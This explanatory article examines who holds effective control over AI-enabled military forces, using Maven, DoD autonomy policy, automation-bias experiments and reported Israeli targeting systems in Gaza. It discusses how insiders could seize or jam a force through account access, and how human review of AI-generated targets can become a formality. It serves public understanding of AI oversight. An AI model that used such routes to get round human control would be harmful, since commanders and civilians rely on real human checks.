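# Who would control AI-enabled forces inside a defense establishment

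## What does it mean to control a military force that runs on software?

An AI-enabled force is a military force that relies on software to find targets, plan strikes or steer weapons. Much of that software learned from data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. The best-known US program, Project Maven, started in 2017, after years of war in which drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. The program produced the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting and command software, which runs on a platform from the data company Palantir. The system reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. If Palantir's claimed growth rate is right, the system had about 80,000 users a year later.

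Those users all depend on the people who chose the data feeds, granted the logins and trained the model, and on the company that maintains the underlying code. So the person with legal command of such a force may not be the one with effective control. Legal command is the authority that law and orders give a person over a force. Effective control is the practical ability to decide what the force does, whether or not the law grants it. The two could differ before computers, since a general whose troops refuse to march has legal command but little effective control. With software, the refusal can also come from someone who never received an order, works in another building or country, and may not be a soldier.

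### The American chain of command

Under section 162 of the U.S. Code's *Combatant commands* chapter, the U.S. military chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the head of a combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services in one region or for one kind of task. Section 164 lets that commander direct the operations, training and logistics of the forces the secretary assigns, organize and employ those forces, pass command functions to subordinates, and convene courts-martial. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, can relay orders along this chain but has no command authority.

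The Army, Navy and Air Force are outside the operational chain of command. They recruit, train and equip units, then hand them over to the combatant commanders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on command of the US military, the failed operation in Iran in 1980 and the Marine deployment to Beirut in 1983 convinced some observers that it was unclear whether the services or the combatant commanders were in charge. Congress responded with the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which put the combatant commanders in charge of operations. The services kept a separate chain, which runs from the president and the secretary of defense through the services' own civilian secretaries. They also kept most of the money, and spending on a combatant command's operations typically goes through the military departments.

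The same division of responsibility applies to weapons that contain software. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the services and defense agencies design, develop and test autonomous weapons, and the combatant commanders use them in ways consistent with that design and testing.

Congress foresaw that a commander's formal authority might not be enough. Section 164 requires the secretary to give each commander enough authority to "exercise effective command" over the forces assigned. But this remedy only adds authority over those forces, which ordinarily do not include the agency that trains a targeting model or the company that maintains the platform.

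One planned headquarters would depart from this rule. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities" that would combine procurement and operations, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command remains a concept, and October 2027 is the target date for a pathway to it. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the budget and buying powers Hegseth described may need legislation. If he gets them, one four-star officer could both command autonomous forces and decide what software they run. Special Operations Command, the model for the plan, already has similar budget and acquisition powers. Elsewhere, only the secretary has authority over both procurement and operations.

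### Three kinds of system

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends options, such as targets, for a person to approve. The Maven Smart System, for example, draws a box around a vehicle in a video feed and lists the aircraft that could hit it.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The Department of Defense distinguishes it from a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if it steers itself to them. For example, a weapon sent to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous if an operator picked out that formation, but a weapon told to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because the operator hasn't selected a target.

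Command software and networks connect the rest of the force. They include the shared map, the tasking tools, the user accounts, and the radio and satellite links that carry a detection to a screen and an order to a weapon. One example is Ukraine's Delta, which volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas.

These boundaries blur in practice. The Maven Smart System, for example, both recommends targets and transmits the order to strike them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that any software able to select and engage targets without an operator should count as an autonomous weapon, because the official definition depends on the operator's role, not on hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* accepts that people routinely confuse the categories but asks only for tighter wording. The classification affects control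 because the 2023 directive covers only weapon systems. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Software that selects targets in the same way can be fielded without that review if the department does not class it as a weapon system. In June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

### Four powers

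Effective control over any of these systems consists of four powers. The power to order is the ability to make a system act, for example by approving a strike. The power to stop is the ability to prevent it from acting, through refusal, lockout or withdrawal of a service it needs. The power to configure is the ability to change its settings, data feeds, user permissions and thresholds, which are numerical cut-offs such as the score above which software lists something as a target. The power to modify is the ability to change the code or retrain the models.

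This test is original to this reference, and no statute or doctrine uses it. The nearest official terms come from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), a directive on AI in national security. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and "steerability" as the ability to shape its internal behavior toward given objectives. Neither definition covers who controls the system, so a system could fully meet both while controlled by someone unknown to the president.

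The powers to order, configure and modify an AI-enabled force can lie with different people because each requires something different. Giving orders requires a recognized place in the approval process. Configuring the software requires administrator access. Modifying it requires source code, training data, computers and people who can use them, and a brigade commander usually has none of these.

Rules and contracts reinforce the split. If engineers change an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms so much that it falls outside the earlier approval, the directive requires a new review by two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, none of whom is in the operational chain of command. Only the deputy secretary can waive the review, in cases of urgent military need. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that Pentagon rules in force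 since September 8, 2026, make development teams fully accountable for what AI-assisted code does. Ownership is split in a similar way. *Project Maven*, an article on a mirror of Wikipedia and so a weak source, attributes to the program's first chief, Drew Cukor, the principle that the vendor owns the platform and the customer owns the configurations on top. If that is accurate, the government may freely change Maven's settings and its own targeting logic but cannot count on being able to rewrite the underlying platform.

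### One strike, from sensor to detonation

The strike below and its numbers are invented, but its division of labor is based on public accounts of the Maven Smart System. A combatant command is hunting a truck that carries a missile launcher.

An Air Force surveillance drone films a road, and its video enters the command's software as one feed among many. In 2024, the Middle East command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources, by the journalist Katrina Manson's count. A data engineer on the command's staff decided which feeds to include.

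A computer-vision model scans the video and gives the truck a score of 0.74 for "launcher." The model comes from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's agency for imagery and maps, which took on this work for the real Maven in 2022. The staff engineer has set the threshold for flagging an object at 0.7, so a yellow box appears on the screen. At 0.8, the truck would have driven on unflagged, and no commander would have known there was a decision to make.

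A captain in the targeting cell sees the box because an account administrator, who works for a contractor, gave her login the right permissions. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs data and AI programs across the Pentagon, pays for the license. She selects the truck. The platform, which Palantir's engineers maintain, ranks the available aircraft and drones by time to strike, distance and fuel, and she picks a one-way attack drone.

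She cannot approve the strike herself. The combatant commander has delegated that authority to a colonel, who hears a military lawyer's advice, compares the expected civilian deaths with the limit his superiors have set, and approves. His approval is the only act in the story that draws directly on the chain of legal authority from the president.

The order travels over a satellite link that a private company operates, on frequencies that another Pentagon office cleared. The drone launches. It is semi-autonomous because the colonel approved this particular truck as the target, although the manufacturer's guidance software steers the drone. Near the target, jamming cuts the link. The manufacturer's engineers decided months ago what the drone would do if this happened, under a rule that the weapon must break off or request new input if it cannot stay within the limits its commander intended.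 The truck is still where it was expected, so the drone flies on and detonates.

| Person or body in the invented strike | Order | Stop | Configure | Modify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel who approves | Yes | Yes, by refusing | No | No |
| Staff data engineer | No | Yes, by cutting a feed or raising the threshold | Yes | No |
| Account administrator | No | Yes, by suspending logins | Yes, for permissions | No |
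| Imagery agency | No | Yes, by withdrawing the model | No | Yes, for the model |
| Platform contractor | No | Yes, if the software needs its support | Only where the government grants access | Yes, for the platform |
| Satellite company | No | Yes, by cutting the link | No | No |

All six can stop the strike, at least for a while, but only one can order it. That is true only because a person approves each target. Suppose the colonel had instead launched an autonomous weapon to patrol the road and attack any launcher it found. Anyone who retrained its model to classify delivery vans as launchers would be choosing what it destroys, because the colonel would not check each target before the attack. The fewer people there are in the process, the closer the power to modify the software comes to the power to order strikes.

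### The power to stop is not the power to command

Suppose a company has sold an army 3,000 drones, each of which needs a new software key from the company's server every month. If the company stops issuing keys after a quarrel, the fleet is grounded within weeks. But the company cannot send a drone against a target, because the crews do not work for it and a key only lets the motor start. It has a veto, which it can trade for concessions, such as a promise not to use the drones in a particular war. How much it can demand depends on how soon the army can fly something else. If the same server also installs updates that nobody in the army inspects, the company can modify how the drones behave as well.

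In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means," that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though this requirement can be waived for up to a year. A contract clause gives the government grounds to sue or cancel, but the company still controls the key server, and canceling the contract would not get a grounded fleet flying again.

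If an account administrator suspends a general's login, her map goes blank and she can no longer approve strikes through the software. She can still give orders by telephone, and her units must obey them. She can also have the administrator removed and, if he is a soldier, court-martialed. He has gained no authority over anyone, and no crew will fire at his request.

He becomes far more dangerous if he logs in as her instead of locking her out, because the software then delivers his orders under her name. A crew that finds an order strange may call back to check and discover the deception, but an uncrewed launcher that accepts any properly authenticated command will not. Whether someone in his position could seize a force, rather than merely jam it, depends on how many people he must still deceive or recruit.

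Most people who can stop a weapon from being used do so as a routine part of their jobs. Before a US unit can switch on a new counter-drone system, offices other than its commander's must approve the system's network connection, radio frequencies, safety and legality. Officials in these offices can delay the weapon's use but cannot fire it. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum that Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026, to shorten commanders' long waits for these approvals. Any office that rejects a request must now sign an explanation, and a requester who hears nothing for 30 days must notify the secretary's front office.

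Inside a defense establishment, four groups could gather enough of these powers to control a force. Field commanders have the legal authority to order strikes, but they act on what the software shows them. Central staffs write the rules, set many of the thresholds and can see much of what field commanders see, over the same networks. The military's engineers run the data feeds and accounts and, in some units, write the code. Contractors build and maintain most of the large platforms and often know them better than the military does. Supplier states and companies outside the establishment, including the AI firms whose models now run inside military software, can withhold parts, updates, network access or the models themselves.

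## What do field commanders decide when software finds and ranks the targets?

A field commander who uses the Maven Smart System decides which kinds of target matter most, who may approve strikes, and whether to approve a particular strike. In between, staff and software determine which objects the commander sees and in what order possible attacks appear. The commander's control therefore depends on how much choice those steps leave, and on whether people still check the software's suggestions when targets arrive quickly.

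### The Maven workflow, step by step

Commanders start by setting priorities. Under US joint targeting doctrine, the military's official procedure for choosing what to fire at, they are responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A commander might put missile launchers ahead of supply trucks, and the staff then looks for launchers. Commanders have the most options at this stage because the software has not yet removed any.

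Maven's users can switch types of data on and off, but only for feeds that someone has connected. Staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Maven puts those detections on one map. Drew Cukor, the program's first chief, said in an interview cited by CSIS that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analyzing it. If Maven has shifted that ratio, staff can think longer about each target, unless commanders use the saved time to strike more targets.

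Computer-vision models then flag possible targets. The software narrows the commander's choices most at this step, and the commander can't see it happening. Suppose 100 missile launchers and 10,000 other vehicles are on the roads. The model flags 80 of the launchers and mistakenly flags 40 of the other vehicles, and analysts remove 36 of those 40. The commander receives 84 nominations, 95 percent of them correct, and has good reason to trust the list. But the list omits the 20 launchers that the model missed, and nobody will look for them unless another source reveals them.

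An analyst checks that each object the software has boxed is really there, then nominates it, or proposes it for attack. According to DefenseScoop, users can nominate one target or several at once, and the software gathers the data attached to each detection. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, needed three mouse clicks to create a detection in a public demonstration in March 2026. He then moved it to the next stage. The officer who receives a nomination may not know whether the analyst studied the detection carefully or only glanced at it before clicking.

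Maven next ranks the possible attacks. If speed counts most, a fast jet with a large bomb could rank above a slower drone whose smaller warhead would endanger fewer people nearby. The commander can choose the drone but has to know why it is better. Large language models may narrow the options further. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the government's imagery agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action.

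The officer with approval authority then approves the nomination, rejects it, or sends it back. After the strike, users watch the results through surveillance feeds in the same system. That makes assessment a weak check on some errors. If the model mistook a van for a launcher, the burned-out van can look much like a burned-out launcher on the same camera.

### One target every 86 seconds

Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system. Stanley later told a conference that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Another official said at the conference that the number of Maven users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September.

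A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If one person spent ten minutes on each target, the review would take about 167 staff hours, which 14 people could cover in 12-hour shifts. If five people, including a lawyer and the approving officer, each spent ten minutes on every target, it would take about 833 hours, or 70 people on 12-hour shifts. A large headquarters can find 70 people, even though CSIS also reports that Maven let a targeting cell of about 20 match one that once drew on more than 2,000. Careful review was therefore possible, but no one can tell from the strike count whether it happened.

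One commander could not have carefully approved every strike. Even working without sleep, that commander would have had 86 seconds for each. Ten approving officers on duty at all times would each have had about 14 minutes per target. So the top commander must have controlled most strikes only by setting priorities and limits and choosing the officers who approved them.

The first day may also be misleading, because staff can review the targets for a planned opening attack weeks in advance. Over the 38 days, the average was about 342 targets a day, or one every four minutes. That is slower, but staff can't review a target ahead of time if it first appears in the middle of a war.

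Officials say that people made the decisions. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, who wrote during the war that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that viewers of Stanley's demonstration had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war. Both statements concern who gives the final approval, and both can be true even if the software largely determined which targets came up for approval.

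### Autonomous weapons: deciding before there is a target

A commander who launches an autonomous weapon approves conditions for an attack instead of a specific target. The main conditions are the area the weapon may search, how long it may search, and the type of object it may attack. The weapon then picks the individual targets. With some weapons, which the Pentagon calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons, an operator can watch the weapon and stop it, but it can attack without the operator's approval.

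These conditions also determine how many mistakes the commander should expect. Suppose a weapon may attack missile launchers in an area that contains three launchers and 200 delivery vans, and its model mistakes one van in 100 for a launcher. If the weapon examines every vehicle and has enough munitions, it will attack about two vans. In an area twice as large, with 400 vans, it will attack about four. A commander approving individual strikes might have spotted each van and refused the strike, but one who delegates in advance can only shrink the area, shorten the search, choose a target that is harder to confuse with civilian objects, or decide not to launch the weapon. That decision relies on an error rate supplied by whoever tested the model.

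Commanders can more easily delegate attacks in advance against some types of target, such as air-defense radars, because civilian vehicles don't transmit like them. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, hunts enemy radar emitters, and Just Security argues that it already met the Pentagon's technical definition of an autonomous weapon. Delegating attacks on military trucks is harder because a civilian van may look a lot like one.

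A commander's choice of target can look specific at launch but be unclear by the time the weapon arrives. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover when the swarm arrives. The swarm would then have to determine which tanks still count as part of the target the commander selected. It's unclear whether it may hunt individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation, or whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible if it hit something else.

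A drone's settings can also change how much control its commander has. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can run a whole mission while an operator supervises. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the operator still made the final decision to attack or abort. If a software setting enforces that rule, whoever can change the setting can take that decision away from the commander.

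Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining which targets to hit. But he said people must first be confident that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered," according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Field commanders can't get that confidence by inspecting each target, so it has to come from testing.

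### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate." According to Just Security, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment varies with the situation.

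The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the 2012 version, and neither that version nor the 2023 one contains the phrase "human in the loop." A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, a practice the department could change without amending the directive.

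The three senior officials who review most new autonomous weapons must verify that the design allows for human judgment, that attacks stay within the time and area the commander intended, and that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Before fielding, they also check the training, the test results and the procedures for switching the weapon off. By approving or rejecting these weapons, they decide which ones a field commander can have.

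Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against objects such as incoming missiles. Combatant commanders may not widen these exemptions. For example, they could not let a base-defense gun that automatically shoots down drones also select people at the fence as targets unless the senior officials approved it.

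Whether any of this covers Maven depends on whether Maven is a weapon system. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, relaying an article in WIRED, reports that Army General Christopher Donahue answered "absolutely" when Manson asked him whether it was one, although the Pentagon's position is that it is not. Even if the account is accurate, one general's opinion does not change the classification.

The 2023 version was still in force in June 2026, when the White House ordered an update by September 3 and annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early October.

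Bloomberg reports that the military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without a public announcement, adding a chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter anticipates a shift from today's practice, in which people initiate actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." It raises the possibility that the speed of war will require completely autonomous systems, but it also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. The doctrine still holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. If the military adopts AI-initiated systems, commanders would remain responsible for actions they no longer decide to start.

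### Do people follow bad advice from a machine?

Approval gives a commander little control if the person approving usually accepts whatever the software recommends. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is rejecting machine advice even when it is good.

The largest experiment on how people respond to AI advice in a national security setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). In 2022, they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian participants all lived in cities. For each aircraft, participants saw a partly hidden picture and had seven or ten seconds to say, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether it belonged to their own military or the enemy's. They then received advice, supposedly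 from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and participants were told either that its source had been extensively tested or that it was still being tested.

Participants were more likely to change their answers when the source had supposedly been tested extensively. Automation bias also varied with experience of AI, in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little are overconfident until they learn more. The participants were members of the public, though, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

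In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with future officers. Of the 529 cadets they invited at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025, 236 finished. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covered the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could work out the right answer without help.

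| Result in the easier rounds with AI advice | West Point cadets | Matched members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all such rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when its advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all such rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The estimates in the middle row are the most useful for judging a commander's approval, because they show how often people follow the software when it is wrong. Cadets did so about one time in 12, and the public nearly one time in five. Kahn and colleagues treat the bottom row as evidence of algorithm aversion in both groups. But the number of rounds they report is about what they would get by counting every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, many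 of the people counted as rejecting correct advice had already answered correctly.

The cadets did better, but the study can't show that training was the reason. They also differed from the public in other ways, including a stronger background in science and engineering, and they took the survey three years later. Because they were students answering a survey for a little course credit, their results may not reflect how tired officers would decide in the third week of a war. Maven operators may also get much less preparation than cadets do. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, from the U.S. Army, describes plans for a standardized eight-hour operator course.

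The experiment probably makes people look more vigilant than they would be with a fielded system. Its AI gave wrong advice about half the time, whereas a useful targeting system should be right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The experiment also couldn't test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, as with the 20 missed launchers in the earlier example.

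Distrusting software when it is right can also cause deaths. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The crew had full control of the decision and made it badly, so overruling the software more often doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

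Cadets switched answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the source was described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. The matched members of the public barely distinguished between the two. Officers should pay attention to test results, but this means anyone who misreports those results can change which targets they approve.

### Is approval control or a formality?

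Commanders arguably keep control because nothing happens without their consent. The approving officer can refuse, and answers for the decision. The software may improve that decision by assembling data for staff and comparing reports from several sensors. The cadets' results also suggest that officers don't automatically accept a machine's recommendations.

Critics reply that consent means little if the officer lacks the time, information or inclination to withhold it. Kahn and colleagues cite several scholars who warn that badly integrated decision-support systems could turn operators into passive recipients of a machine's output. Even a careful officer who follows orders will approve bad targets if standing procedures require staff to trust a model more than its accuracy warrants. Reports that target reviews in Gaza lasted only seconds have shaped much of this debate. Kahn and colleagues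 consider those reports probably wrong, and the reports concern a different army and different software.

The available evidence suggests that approval gives commanders a real veto over the targets they see but little power over any the software leaves out. It is unclear whether they use the veto well. Counting human approvals can't settle this, because both sides expect a person to approve every strike.

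The rate at which officers reject nominations would help show whether their approval is a safeguard, but only alongside the software's error rate. If 5 percent of nominations are wrong and officers reject 5 percent, they may be catching every mistake or rejecting the wrong ones. In a more decisive test, evaluators would slip 50 false targets into a list of 1,000 during an exercise, at wartime pace and without telling the approving officers. Approval is a working safeguard if the officers catch 45 of them, and close to a formality if they catch five. Evaluators could also remove some real targets from the list to see whether anyone notices.

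Records from operations could show how long each officer spent reviewing a nominated target, how often a commander chose something other than the top-ranked option, and whether either number fell as operations sped up. A strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed an estimated 120 children, according to Bloomberg. The Pentagon's investigation could establish who reviewed that target, what information they had, and whether anyone had the time and authority to stop the attack.

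## Who set the targeting thresholds for Israel's AI systems in Gaza?

The most detailed public evidence on who sets an AI targeting system's thresholds comes from Israel's war in Gaza. It suggests that senior commanders set the limit on expected civilian deaths per strike. Nobody outside the military knows who chose the score at which software marked someone as a suspected militant, though one officer described attacking at a lower score on days when targets ran short. The Israeli military denies that software selected targets.

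Most of the detail comes from two investigations. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew partner Local Call, reports the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), published by the New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials and on dozens of military records. All six officers and most of the Times's sources spoke anonymously.

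### What the three systems reportedly do

Lavender marks people, and Abraham's sources said it does so by analyzing surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and giving almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. The score shows how likely the person is to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller allied group. Engineers trained the model on data about known militants, and it looks for the same features in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's elite signals intelligence unit, gives examples of features such a machine could use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

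The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings. According to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, it can generate targets almost automatically, far faster than was previously possible. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) describes it as an aggregator that connects a person of interest to places that keep appearing in intelligence reports. In Gaza, one of those places would probably be the person's family home.

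"Where's Daddy?" tracks people who are already on a list and alerts an officer when one of them enters his home. It does not check whether he is a militant, so any mistake in the list carries over to the alert. The alert can also be out of date by the time of the strike. One officer told +972 Magazine about a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved his family elsewhere by 3 a.m., when the air force bombed the building with two other families inside.

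A military data science team trained Lavender, according to a source who worked with it. Evidence suggests the team belonged to Unit 8200. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, "Col. Yoav," the head of the unit's Data Science and AI center, described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said the military first used it in May 2021. Press accounts usually link the Gospel to the military's targets directorate, an office set up in 2019 to prepare targets in bulk. During the war, hundreds of intelligence officers at several bases used such tools, and Kingsley reports that units used them differently.

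### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of this. In a public statement it has since updated, the IDF (2024) called it "completely false" that AI systems autonomously select targets or that the military uses them to strike in breach of international law. Under its standing procedures, a trained analyst must identify every target and an authorized intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after considering legal, humanitarian and other advice. The procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for each strike and don't allow commanders to approve strikes by category.

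The statement also describes the two best-known tools. The Gospel suggests physical objects for an analyst to research, and the analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion. Lavender is a "general-purpose database" that cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups. The military says it regularly updates Lavender and verifies the data. It also says Lavender is not a list of people approved for attack, and that nobody may be targeted solely because he appears in it. According to the military, both tools make analysts better informed and reduce errors.

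The IDF told the Guardian that it had no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It denied having "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes." It also defended its use of unguided bombs as standard practice among developed militaries, and said most of the munitions it used were precision-guided.

Some of the military's earlier statements fit this account poorly. In one quoted in the Northeast Herald, it said that the Gospel used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace," with the goal of a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. That could be consistent with the later denial if an analyst really examined every recommendation. Col. Yoav's lecture is harder to reconcile with the claim that the military has no predictive system. Abraham obtained footage and slides of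 the lecture, so this evidence doesn't depend on an anonymous source. The military could argue that the lecture described a different system, or that it had stopped using the machine by the time of its reply.

Kingsley's reporting partly supports each side. Sixteen soldiers and officials told the Times that Israel had long kept databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, one of them code-named Lavender. That resembles the military's description, and Kingsley does not mention a score. But three officers said some units treated anyone listed in Lavender as a confirmed militant. The military replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. If Lavender is only a database, the important decision is whom to enter in it.

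Three decisions determined what such tools did in Gaza: whom the engineers counted as an "operative" in the training data, what score put a person on the list, and how many expected civilian deaths were allowed per strike. Different people seem to have made each decision.

### Who counted as an "operative"

A source who worked with Lavender's data science team said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely when training the model. The team's examples of militants included civil defense workers, and it also used data from employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants. He objected that this would make the model more likely to pick out civilians, because it would learn the communication patterns of people with civilian jobs.

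This claim rests on one anonymous person's account. He did not give the rank of whoever chose the examples or say whether a senior officer approved them. The choice must have come before the military authorized wide use of Lavender's lists, about two weeks into the war, and may have come before the war began.

In a related decision on October 7, 2023, senior Israeli commanders allowed the military to bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home, whatever his rank. In earlier wars, according to Abraham's sources, the military had bombed only senior Hamas commanders at home, after officers spent a long time confirming each one's identity. Kingsley reports that the definition of a military target also covered lookouts and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds.

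Commanders decided whom soldiers were allowed to attack, but the people the software suggested depended on its training data. A general could have ordered strikes on Hamas fighters and received a list that included men whose phone habits resembled a rescue worker's. Unless someone told him what was in the training data, he would have had no way to tell those men from the fighters.

The definition also affects the error rate that the military accepted. Abraham reports that checkers found 90 percent accuracy in identifying a person's "affiliation with Hamas," and that the other 10 percent were not members of its military wing. But a person can be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. If the checkers counted policemen on Hamas's payroll as correct, more than 10 percent of the people on the list were outside the military wing.

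### The score that put a person on the list

Col. Yoav said in his lecture, "We rank the results and determine the threshold," but stressed that people would make the eventual decisions. His "we" suggests that the engineers set the threshold, at least before the war, though he may have meant the military in general.

During the war, the threshold seems to have changed with the demand for targets. Abraham's most senior source, whom he calls B., served in a target operation room. B. said that on days without enough highly rated targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold," and that superiors shouted at his team to bring more. When the military defined an operative more broadly, the system flagged police officers and civil defense staff. B. didn't specify who approved each change, and no cut-off score has become public. His account is evidence that pressure from superiors lowered the threshold,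 but not that a general chose a particular number.

The reporting gives more detail about the decision to trust Lavender's lists. Four of Abraham's six sources said Lavender marked about 37,000 people, and B. said that was the peak. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names. When the sample showed 90 percent accuracy, the army authorized sweeping use of the lists, and officers no longer had to look at the raw intelligence behind a junior target. Abraham doesn't report who signed that authorization or their rank.

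His sources said the remaining human check was to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups' military wings include no women. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day. A later +972 Magazine analysis attributes this well-known figure to "intelligence officers," but in the original investigation it seems to come from one officer describing his own routine. Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment, doubt such reports. The military says it always requires an independent examination by an analyst.

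If the 20-second check was real, a shortage of staff doesn't fully explain it. Checking each of 37,000 names for ten minutes would take about 6,200 hours, or five days for 100 people working 12-hour shifts. But ten minutes might be too short to establish who was carrying a phone, and B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. Another officer argued that a junior militant wasn't worth an analyst's time, which would make the short check a choice about how much error to accept.

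Officers well below the high command could also change who was at risk. One told Abraham that he added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen. He later saw this as a serious decision that no one at a high level had made.

The officers' accounts conflict on timing. The army reportedly approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, but an officer called E. told +972 that mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. If E. is right, the lists led to less of that bombing than the investigation implies. Another source said everyone Lavender had marked entered the tracking software a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades moved into Gaza. Without records of strikes and the intelligence behind them, outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate.

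### How a small change adds thousands of names

The accuracy check applied only to the list that existed when staff drew the sample. If officers later lowered the cut-off, the share of wrong names probably rose, and it could have risen quickly because the software was scoring a whole population.

In this example, every number is invented except Gaza's population of 2.3 million. Suppose 30,000 residents are militants and 2,270,000 are not. The false-positive rate is the share of those 2,270,000 whom the model wrongly lists as militants.

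| Cut-off score | Militants listed | False-positive rate | Others wrongly listed | Total names | Share of list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 21,000 (70%) | 0.1% | 2,270 | 23,270 | 9.8% |
| 75 | 24,000 (80%) | 0.3% | 6,810 | 30,810 | 22.1% |
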